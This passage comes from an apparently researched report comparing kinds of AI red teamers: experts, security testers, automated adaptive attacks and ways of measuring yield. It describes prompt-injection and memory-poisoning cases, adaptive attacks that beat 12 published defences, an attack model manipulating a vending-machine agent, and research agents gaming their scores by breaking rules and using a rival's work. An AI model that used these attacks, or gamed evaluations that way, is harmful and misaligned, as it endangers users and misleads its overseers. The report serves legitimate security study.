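| One crimson | Operations | Internet and model A | 2.12 |
| One crimson | Operations | Internet and model B | 1.25 |
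| One black | Language models and jailbreaking | Internet and model B | 5.24 |

Access to a model made no statistically significant difference to the red cells' scores, though the exercise could not have detected a difference smaller than about one point. The score of 1.25 may be a misprint, because RAND's component scores for that cell imply about 1.9, but the cell ranks last either way.

After studying the chat logs and talking to the black cell's members, Mouton and colleagues at RAND concluded that jailbreaking skill had not influenced the cell's result. The members had read the academic literature diligently and interpreted it well, and they hadn't relied on the model for the central tactics of their plan. If this is right, people with no biology background studied for a few weeks and did better than teams that had one. That counts against selecting testers by their degrees. But the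 crimson cells also lacked a biology background, and they did very badly.

One cell's result is weak evidence. Only four judges scored the black cell's plan, and it didn't go through the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Taking off half a point would leave it at about 4.7, below the best red cell's 5.11. The red cells themselves ranged from 1.98 to 5.11, with a standard deviation of about 0.86, despite their similar make-up, and the black cell may have had three unusually good researchers. The exercise also scored attack plans rather than counting the flaws each team found in a model, and it used models from summer 2023 that developers have long since replaced.

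RAND's study may show most clearly why expert judges are needed. One red cell told RAND that it had gotten the information it needed from model B, but the expert judges gave its plan the lowest score of any red cell.

### When models outscore the specialists

Specialists no longer outperform models on many written biology tests. Zhang and colleagues report that a leading model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical troubleshooting questions, even within the experts' own specialities. In their own study, novices with language models scored 27.7% on that test, compared with 22.2% for experts who could use the internet but not AI. On a test about human pathogens, the novices scored 41.3% and the experts 31.0%. In molecular biology, the experts outscored the novices by 32.5% to 25.3%, but models working alone scored 49.2%. These scores look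 low because each question lists several statements and gives credit only for picking exactly the right set.

By November 2026, a wide range of models had beaten the expert reference score of 33% on the molecular biology test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, compares 13 open models, which scored between 43.2% and 59.3%. The report warns that such scores don't establish whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow or improve a user's experimental work.

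Zhang and colleagues write that even human experts can no longer reliably evaluate how well models perform. That would be a serious problem for using experts as judges, but the claim may be too strong. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. An expert who couldn't answer a question in half an hour might still find the mistake in a model's answer by spending an afternoon with the references, as Chang and colleagues' reviewers did with the irrelevant citations. Such checking will work less well as mistakes become rarer and subtler.

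Another option is to check the model's answers against experimental results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an OpenAI test built on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the result supports a given hypothesis. The academics supply results that the model cannot have read, and nobody has to trust their opinion of its answers. Twenty-one results is a small sample, and the test needs new ones as the old ones are published.

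Experts are also needed to explain test results. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how specialists reread transcripts from a 2025 trial in which novices used language models during laboratory work. The specialists found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Someone who knew only the trial's result could easily have blamed the novices' lack of skill alone and expected better models to make no difference.

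Software can take over some of the marking. Wu and colleagues built an automatic grader and compared it with physicians on 1,410 judgments. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.804 between the grader and the physicians, and 0.784 among the physicians themselves. In biology, however, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* that their grader needs a more rigorous study before anyone can draw firm conclusions about its accuracy. Even a perfect grader applies a marking scheme that somebody else wrote, and testers can exploit that scheme, as they did in Anthropic's first bounty.

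### Pairing experts with prompters

Experts are expensive and scarce. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a project on a Chinese medical model, 160 physicians from 14 specialties spent two months reviewing tasks. But 47% of them were first- or second-year residents, who are experts only in a loose sense.

Many experts are also poor at drawing out what a model can do. Wu and colleagues ran a trial in which 101 physicians worked on cases, sometimes with GPT-5.4. When the physicians used it, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges per case and often left its good recommendations out of their plans. They were trying to treat patients rather than attack a model, but a tester who stops after two messages won't get much out of a model that refuses. In RAND's exercise, one red cell found model A so unhelpful that it returned to using Google.

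The usual response is to pair experts with skilled prompters, as both medical exercises did by mixing clinicians with technical people. This is sensible, but there is little direct evidence that it works better. Neither exercise included a group of clinicians working alone, so we can't tell from them whether mixed groups find more than clinicians would on their own. RAND's red cells were already mixed, and the black cell outscored them all.

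The better argument for pairing is that it saves the expert's time. The expert can spend a morning choosing targets, leave the prompter to work on them for a week, and then read the results. The expert should also read a random sample of the transcripts the prompter discarded, in case the prompter missed something important. If the expert reads 30 and finds nothing dangerous, up to about 10% of the discarded transcripts could still be dangerous, at 95% confidence. That result is reassuring when the worst likely outcome is a wrong billing code, but much less so when the subject is biological weapons.

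Developers can also give the expert a version of the model that doesn't refuse, as OpenAI did for SecureBio. The expert then doesn't need a prompter to learn what the model knows, but this version may exaggerate what an attacker could get, because some jailbreaks make a model's answers much less accurate. To judge how dangerous the product people can use is, the expert still needs to see the answers that a prompter got past the safeguards.

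## Security specialists and attacks on whole systems

A security specialist sees the hospital's assistant as one program among many. The model runs on a server, reads a mailbox, queries a database of patient records and sends messages over a network. Someone who can break into any of these may not need to prompt the model at all. Security specialists also have an established way of working, which AI red teams have only partly adopted.

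### How an engagement runs

Before a penetration test begins, the client and the testers agree on rules of engagement, which cover what the testers may attack, what kind of attacker they should imitate, what they must not do, and what legal protection they have. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a large university's computer science network, with about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. The testers could restart a machine if an attack required it, but they could not delete data or take services offline. If an action seemed more likely to do harm than good, they had to stop and ask.

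The testers next do reconnaissance to learn what exists and which machines respond. Scanning is more detailed and uses software to list the services running on each machine and compare their versions with known flaws. This produces a long list of possible problems, many of them trivial or false, so the testers have to work out which are real and worth pursuing. Lin and colleagues found that weaker testers trusted their scanners too much at this stage, while the best ones checked the results by hand.

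In exploitation, testers use a flaw to show what it would let an attacker do. One flaw often leads to another. At the university, testers got in through default passwords and outdated server software, then tried the passwords they found there on other machines.

The report form covered the affected machine, the severity, the steps to reproduce the flaw and what an attacker would gain. It also included a list of anything the tester had left behind, such as a test account, so that someone could remove it.

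### When the target contains a language model

A language model can reveal information about the system around it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes an operation in which Microsoft's testers used prompts in a language rare in training data to get the system to disclose its internal functions. They then hid instructions in material the system would read, which made it write a script calling those functions. Running the script sent out private user data. A conventional security tester would recognise the sequence of reconnaissance and exploitation, but the testers carried out most of it in ordinary language.

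Permissions matter more than they do in most software, because the model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's. Microsoft's team advises assuming that a model given untrusted input may produce any output and may reveal any private information in that input. The hospital's assistant reads email from strangers, so a tester should assume that a stranger can do whatever the assistant can do. The tester can then ask, for each of the assistant's permissions, what would happen if an outsider controlled it.

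If the assistant also has a memory, an attack can outlast the conversation it started in. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, reports that researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 studies. In one study, an attack used a web page to plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory, and the instructions carried over into later sessions and onto other sites. Testers would miss this if they judged each chat separately, and if they do find it, they have to clean out the memory afterwards.

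Repairs also differ, because programmers can often fix a conventional flaw with a small code change, while many flaws in models have no known fix. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends treating such a flaw as a class, reporting each instance separately, and building defences around the model that don't depend on it behaving well. Security specialists have some practice at this from Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors. Nobody can fully patch it, so the industry blocks particular attacks and adds layers of protection.

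### Two literatures with a gap between them

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* uses a systematic review that compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming by the stages of red teaming each paper mentioned. All the AI papers reported attacking an AI component, but none reported agreeing on scope beforehand, scanning, vulnerability analysis or exploiting ordinary software. The cyber papers covered more stages, but none reported attacking an AI component.

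The split may look this clean partly because of how the reviewers sorted the papers, since a paper about attacking a model would naturally be classed as AI. Published papers are also a poor guide to what working teams do. Microsoft's AI red team, for example, has looked for conventional security flaws since the company set it up in 2018. Still, the split probably affects the tools people use. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, open-source tools for AI red teaming are mostly research code that focuses on the model and leaves out much of the surrounding software.

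### Ordinary flaws in Microsoft's AI products

By October 2024, Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. One of the products was an application that used generative AI to process video and relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the server to contact internal resources on the attacker's behalf. The developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network, since retraining the model would not have fixed the flaw.

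Microsoft's team also cites a flaw that outside researchers found in GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. Both encrypted their replies, but an eavesdropper could infer the length of each token (the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step) and use the lengths to reconstruct the text. Only a safer way of transmitting replies could fix this flaw, which a prompt hacker could have missed even after a year of testing.

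These cases show that ordinary flaws can be serious in AI products, but not how common such flaws are. Only one of Microsoft's five detailed case studies, the one on the video application, is about a conventional security flaw. The other four are about model outputs. The team concentrated on application security in 2021, but its work has since shifted towards harmful content.

### Is AI red teaming a branch of cybersecurity?

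*From Firewalls to Frontiers* argues that AI red teams should test whole systems. Attackers take the easiest way in, whether or not it involves AI, so a team that tests only the model isn't imitating a real attacker. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together, and the right controls can keep a system secure despite an insecure component, so testers have to examine the whole system to judge whether it is secure.

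Extending cybersecurity's existing practices should also be easier than starting again. The field already has rules of engagement, shared tools and coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw and the affected companies agree on how to fix and publicise it. Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Better coordination might have prevented this.

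Opponents think AI is fundamentally different from other software. Some want separate disclosure centres and bounty programmes for AI flaws, and some worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. The paper responds that attackers don't care about the distinction between AI and other software.

I.e. the reply assumes an attacker, and many AI harms don't involve one.

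Microsoft's testers posed as users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one, to see how a chatbot would respond. They also asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss, without specifying either's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. Neither test involved breaking into a system. Microsoft's team thinks harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when someone has worked to get it.

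*From Firewalls to Frontiers* accepts part of this objection. It says such harms fall outside the usual scope of cybersecurity and that security teams should consult psychologists, sociologists, chemists or virologists when testing for them. But if a psychologist has to define the harm and judge the answers, calling the work cybersecurity determines little except who manages the project. In an earlier paper, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, some of the same researchers called red teaming a valuable "big-tent idea" but said that treating it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater" (Feffer and Sinha, 2024).

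The case for a merger is therefore strong for the hospital's assistant, which can send mail and open records, and much weaker for a chatbot that only gives advice.

### AI agents against professional testers

Lin and colleagues compared their ten professionals with AI agents on the university network. Each professional received $2,000 and was asked to work for at least ten hours. The researchers built an agent called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models and a separate module checks their findings. They ran two versions of it and counted only the first ten hours of each. They also tested six existing agents.

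Each finding scored between 1 point (informational) and 8 points (critical) for severity, plus points for how hard it was to detect and exploit. If the tester confirmed a flaw without exploiting it, a fifth of the exploitation points was subtracted instead of the full amount being added. Logging in to a server's management controller with the factory password scored 8 for severity, 3 for detection and 3 for exploitation, a total of 14. One tester confirmed a minor flaw in a screen-sharing service but did not exploit it, and scored 2 for severity plus 2 for detection, minus a fifth of the 8 exploitation points, a total of 2.4.

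| Place | Tester | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
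| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

Three other agents found nothing, two of them because they refused the task. If the scoring had counted only severity, the professional in fourth place would have come first and ARTEMIS would still have come second. The actual winner had done a lot of reconnaissance before the official start.

ARTEMIS could investigate several machines at once, whereas one professional noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it. ARTEMIS also used a command line to break into an old server. None of the professionals got into that server, because their browsers would not load its login page. But ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web page, while ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the same product and moved on. In another case, it reported a successful login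 when the server had only sent it back to the login page.

When Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found all four. This suggests it could carry out the attacks but had trouble recognising where to try them.

The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but it came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional.

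The professionals found 49 distinct flaws between them, but none of them found more than 13. Most flaws appeared in only one or two people's reports. A client who hired one of these testers for ten hours would have missed at least 36 of the 49 flaws, which is a strong argument for hiring several people or adding an agent.

The study was too small for meaningful statistical tests. Real penetration tests usually last one or two weeks, and in this study the IT staff knew about the exercise and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The target was also a conventional network, so the results don't show how well either side would test an AI system.

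### What newer results add

Hack The Box, which runs hacking competitions, gave the same 36 puzzles to teams with AI and teams without it in November 2025. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams with AI solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. The best team without AI solved all 36 puzzles, and the best team with AI solved 32. In a 2026 competition, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents. This doesn't show that agents improved their ranking, because strong teams may have been quicker to adopt them.

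The review that Markovic describes found that agents could handle single stages but often lost track of passwords, sessions and routes from one stage to the next. On one benchmark, only 31% of attempts succeeded from start to finish. An agent called Incalmo did far better, reaching its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks. But at the university it stalled during reconnaissance and was one of the agents that found nothing, so success in a simulation may not carry over to a live network.

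Agents have since improved. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* on 2 December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten UK AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The weaknesses Lin and colleagues saw in 2025 models are therefore a poor guide to what agents can do now.

### Skills that remain scarce

Technical skill at carrying out known kinds of attack is probably becoming less scarce. Testing firms already use AI for routine work. *AI in Penetration Testing*, by CREST, which accredits such firms, reports that 47% of organisations use it for reporting and 44% for vulnerability scanning. CREST also surveyed 26 providers of tests that imitate particular attackers, mostly for the financial sector. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 81% of them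 used AI beyond experiments, but none of the 11 regulated providers who answered the question let it carry out tests on its own.

A regulated firm may forbid autonomy for legal reasons, so this doesn't prove that agents would do the work badly. But the providers' worries suggest where they still want experienced people. Sixty-eight percent named control over the scope of the test as one of their top three risks, and the same share named client data. Someone has to decide whether an agent may try a password it has found, whether an attack worked, and whether the system has been restored. The review of 111 studies warns against letting the same model perform an action and judge whether it succeeded.

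Customers seem cautious as well. Muncaster (2026), in *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%*, reports that the share of organisations relying only on AI automation for testing fell by 20 percentage points. The figures come from Cobalt, which sells penetration testing and has an interest in the result.

People who understand both networks and language models are probably the hardest to find. Nobody seems to have counted them, but the division between the two literatures suggests that few researchers have worked on both. The hospital could hire a network tester and a prompt hacker separately, but they would have to work closely together, because the network tester may not know that a sentence in an email can make the assistant act, and the prompt hacker may not know which of the assistant's actions would let an attacker reach the patient records.

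## Machine learning researchers and automated attacks

When the hospital's assistant refuses a request, a prompt hacker learns only that the wording failed, while a machine learning researcher can sometimes measure how close it came to working. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the researcher may see that a new wording made the forbidden reply a thousand times more likely, even though the model still refused. A program can then keep changing the wording to raise that probability further.

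How much the researcher can measure depends on access to the model, which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) divide into three levels in *The Attacker Moves Second*. An attacker with the model's full parameters can compute gradients, which estimate how small changes to the input would affect the chance of a given output. An attacker with only output probabilities has to find useful changes by trial and error. At the third level, the attacker sees only the text of the replies, as any user does. The hospital's red team would probably have only text, unless the assistant runs on a model whose parameters are public.

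### The adaptive attack loop

Most automated attacks repeat four steps, according to Nasr and colleagues. The program proposes inputs, scores each by how close it brought the target to failing, selects the best, and updates whatever produces the next batch.

In the gradient version, the program edits the attack itself. It uses gradients to guess which replacement tokens would help, tests them and keeps the best. The standard method uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to write an attack of only 20 tokens. The results are also unreliable, because a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect.

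The reinforcement learning version uses a language model as the attacker. In each session, the attacker writes an attack, receives the reply and the score, and tries again, for five rounds. After 32 sessions on the same target, the program adjusts the attacker's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The search version keeps the attacker's parameters fixed and stores a pool of past attempts. It gives a language model some of these attempts with their results and prompts it to write better ones. A second model rates each new attempt from 1 to 10. Without that rating, every attempt before the first success would score zero, and the search would be little better than guessing.

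### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues used these methods on 12 published defences and got past all of them, most with attack success rates above 90%. Most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

| Type of defence | Name | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Extra instructions to the model | RPO | 98% |
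| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90–94% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Above 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

The original tests mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, or general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence. Adapting the attack mattered against MELON, a defence that runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON treats hidden instructions as the cause. Given a description of this design, the attack program quickly found text that made the agent avoid the malicious action whenever it was summarising.

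Calling this work "automated" is slightly misleading, because the researchers chose a method for each defence, wrote separate scoring rules for the reinforcement learning attacker, and gave it the methods section of each defence's paper. People in a competition run alongside the automated attacks also beat every defence they faced.

For the search attack, the headline rate is the share of 80 simulated office scenarios in which at least one attack worked within 800 queries, not the chance that a single hostile email would succeed. The rate also depends on the model behind the defence. With GPT-5 Mini, the search beat Spotlighting in 47% of scenarios and PIGuard in 49%. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise those figures, but they didn't test this.

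They also left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because their attack would have been certain to fail in most of the scenarios. These defences limit what an agent can do, so they don't suit many tasks. For the hospital, though, the reason for leaving them out may be the most useful point in the paper, because if text in an incoming email can't change which actions the assistant takes, it matters much less whether a filter catches that text.

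### How attack programs game their scores

An attack program maximises its score, even when the score no longer measures what the researcher cares about. In the test of StruQ, the attacker had to make a model print a chosen phrase instead of doing its task. The program learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. These attacks scored highly but revealed nothing about StruQ. Someone who didn't know about that tendency could easily have reported that StruQ was broken, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand.

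Most studies also use a language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, and attackers can exploit the judge's mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 replies that one automatic judge had marked as harmful. People agreed in only 1,437 cases, or about 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round.)

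Some attacks exploit such mistakes by accident. One popular method tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the reply the judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless replies, it will produce about ten false alarms over 10,000 variations, and the attack will seem to succeed even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

Schwinn and colleagues conclude that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip. This probably understates their accuracy in ordinary use, because the sample left out everything the first judge had marked safe, including plain refusals, which are easy to classify. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, a 2026 paper on how models refuse, a judge agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies. All five of its errors overstated the attack's success.

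Other judges err in the opposite direction and miss harmful replies. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares several judges with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the job caught 97.4% of the harmful ones, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. If 50 of 100 replies were harmful and these accuracy figures held, the classifier would give a success rate of about 58%, and the weakest chat model would give 3% or 4%. Adding one sentence of refusal to the start of a harmful reply changed the chat models' verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases.

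Which errors matter more depends on how the tester will use the results. In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) built a system that chose its next attacks based on which earlier ones had worked. One judge caught 98.8% of malicious code, but more than a third of its flags were false, which would have led the system to pursue weaknesses that didn't exist. They chose a judge that caught only 75% but was right 88% of the time. A tester deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer the first judge.

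Researchers can correct for false alarms by having people label a sample of the flagged replies. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) uses this method. If a fraction p of flags are correct and the judge flags K replies to one request, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p at 0.5, one flag counts as half a success and three flags count as 0.875. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but an attack that exploits one weakness in a judge may produce the same error three times, so someone still has to read the replies.

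### Success on a benchmark and real harm

Judging compliance, even perfectly, doesn't show that an answer is dangerous. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to assess whether the model was trying to comply, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful. The 22% is therefore not an estimate of the share of replies that could have helped a criminal.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss of quality without handling dangerous material. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers. All the jailbreaks they tried got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. This agrees with Cunningham and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4. A high attack success rate on dangerous questions therefore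 mainly shows that the refusals failed.

### Writing the task

Every attack program starts from instructions that a person wrote or approved. Of the 228 earlier works that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 38 used human testers and 190 used automated testers. The instructions varied in 13 ways and ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words.

The researchers took five real instruction sheets from organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI. They had a language model rewrite each sheet for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on every target. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

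| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Names a broad harm / a subtype / one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The partial recovery for very specific instructions came entirely from attacks aimed at psychological harm. For physical harm and loss of autonomy, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. On the largest model, GLM-5.2, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with about 5% when the instructions named a subtype or a particular weapon.

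A lower success rate may therefore mean that the attacker asked for something more serious. Rewarding testers for their success rate gives them a reason to keep the instructions vague and collect easy failures.

The findings on examples and definitions are weaker than those on specificity. Feffer and colleagues varied specificity deliberately, but examples and definitions came with the original sheets, and there were only five of these, which differed in many other ways. The pattern held when they repeated the experiment with a stronger attacker and with a stronger target. In their statistical model, changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target (1.31).

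Automation thus moves much of the human judgement to the start of the exercise, when someone must decide which harms to name, which examples to give, what counts as success and what the attacker may access. If the hospital only tells the program to "make the assistant cause harm", the program may return hundreds of rude messages. Given a pharmacist's list of high-risk drugs, it could focus all its attempts on those drugs.

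### Attacks that AI systems devise

In late 2024, OpenAI wrote that automated red teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. Results from 2026 are much stronger.

*Claudini* (2026) describes coding agents that wrote new attack algorithms. The researchers gave the agents more than 30 published methods, a scoring program and a fixed computing budget, and let them revise their work repeatedly. Against an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, the agents' best method got 80% of 40 new questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past the filter, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Against a Meta model hardened to resist prompt injection, a method the agents had developed on unrelated models had a 100% success rate, compared with 82% for the best existing method. These methods need access to the target's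 parameters, so they wouldn't work directly on a closed commercial product.

The agents mostly recombined and tuned published ideas, and did much worse when they started with only one method. They also gamed their scores. After about 95 versions, one began using longer attacks than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds. Its score improved, but its attacks did no better on questions it hadn't trained on. Another found a rival agent's work on the shared computers and tried to build on it, so the researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. An expert had to set aside test questions in advance and recognise what the agents were doing.

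*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 further, specifically to attack other models. It trained against several defending models that were learning at the same time. The attacker earned a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their tasks. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack, so the researchers added more defenders with different weaknesses.

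They also had to define "valid" carefully, to rule out some ways of scoring well without finding a flaw. An attacker might control the text of a web page but not the agent's search tool, so a program gave no reward for attacks that changed anything a real outsider couldn't reach. For jailbreaks, they rejected requests that already contained the forbidden material and only asked for it in another form, such as a translation.

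OpenAI's post *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, an automated attacker, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from the prompt injection contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, compared with 13% for human red teamers. The 13% probably understates the human success rate. Gray Swan's sample contains 109 successful attacks on GPT-5.1, with at most nine per scenario, so people must have beaten it in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or about 32%. OpenAI's figure may be lower because it used fewer scenarios or averaged over individual attacks. GPT-Red's lead would still be large if the human rate were 32%.

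GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a working vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. People had supplied all three goals and a description of the system.

Attackers without special training can also find many failures. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes an automated campaign against three Anthropic models, run without a human expert. It produced 1,315 harmful replies from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, counting only those that at least four of five judge models confirmed. Most successes came within one or two revisions of the prompt. Requiring agreement filters out errors made by a single judge, but it can't catch errors that all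 five share.

### Whether people lose effect as models improve

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target models. They removed the safety training from 22 models so that the models would agree to attack, then had them use four jailbreak methods that imitate human tactics. They measured success as the share of 50 harmful requests that the target answered at least once, usually in up to 25 tries. Stronger models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

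The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They converted each score p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and defined the capability gap g as the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. Across targets, the median relationship was:

log-odds of success = 1.73g − 0.79

To forecast how well people would do, they assumed that a human red teamer would score 89.8% on the test. The formula gives a success rate of about 31% against a target with the same score, 11% against a target scoring 95%, and about 2% against one scoring 98%.

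No human testers took part, so this extrapolates from language models to people. It treats a person as a fixed test score, although people learn from each attack and may work on one target for weeks. The test also misses much of what makes a model hard to attack. Four early Llama models resisted far better than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. The attacker's score can also mislead, since GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and became a much better attacker through training for that task.

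Still, the forecast is plausible for people who type prompts without tools, particularly if developers keep training models against programs like GPT-Red. In Wallace and colleagues' tests on the contest scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate fell below 4% per attempt against GPT-5.6, a model trained on its attacks. Few people working by hand are likely to do better on those scenarios.

The forecast doesn't cover people who direct attack programs or look for threats that nobody has written into a scenario. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not, and OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party red teamers alongside it. At the hospital, GPT-Red could probably write a better hostile email than anyone on the team, but someone would first have to realise that a referral letter from another clinic could carry the same attack.

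## How to compare the yield of different red teamers

If the hospital can pay for ten testers, it needs to know the yield of each kind of tester to decide whom to hire. Yield is the number of distinct, valid and serious flaws that a tester or team finds for a given amount of time or money. Most studies report attack success rates instead, but a tester who finds one easy flaw and exploits it repeatedly can have a high success rate and a poor yield.

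### What success rates leave out

Dreadnode, an AI security company, runs Crucible, a site where anyone can attack language models in set puzzles, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of these puzzles. In the same data, only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved the puzzles they took on 48.79% of the time.

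In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts (63%) to draw harmful behaviour from a model. Each attempt was a whole conversation, with 6.7 exchanges on average, so this rate is not directly comparable with 1.97%. Counting every exchange as an attempt would give about 9%. Even then, the tasks would be too different to judge from these rates who was more skilled.

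Denominators can also differ within a single study. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a paper that reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method drew 392 replies to each request and submitted the most promising one for judging, while the older method got one reply. A request that works 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. They also sent a Llama 2 model requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a higher randomness setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

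Differences in effort can look like differences in skill. Mulla and colleagues report that users who automated their attacks solved 69.5% of the puzzles they took on, compared with 47.6% for users who worked by hand. But automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual sessions averaged 8.0. The researchers also used the number of requests to decide which sessions to label as automated, so the comparison is partly between users who made many attempts and users who made few. More than half of the "automated" cases also included manual sessions.

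People on Crucible also chose their own targets. Someone who solves a puzzle by hand in two minutes has no reason to write a program for it, as Mulla and colleagues acknowledge, so people used programs disproportionately on harder puzzles. The hardest puzzle attracted 55,201 attempts, about a quarter of the total, and only 0.03% of them succeeded. Excluding that puzzle would raise the overall success rate from 1.97% to about 2.6% without anyone becoming more skilled. A tester who spends a week on the hardest target will look worse than one who spends it on the easiest, although the hospital might learn much more from the tester who chose the hardest.

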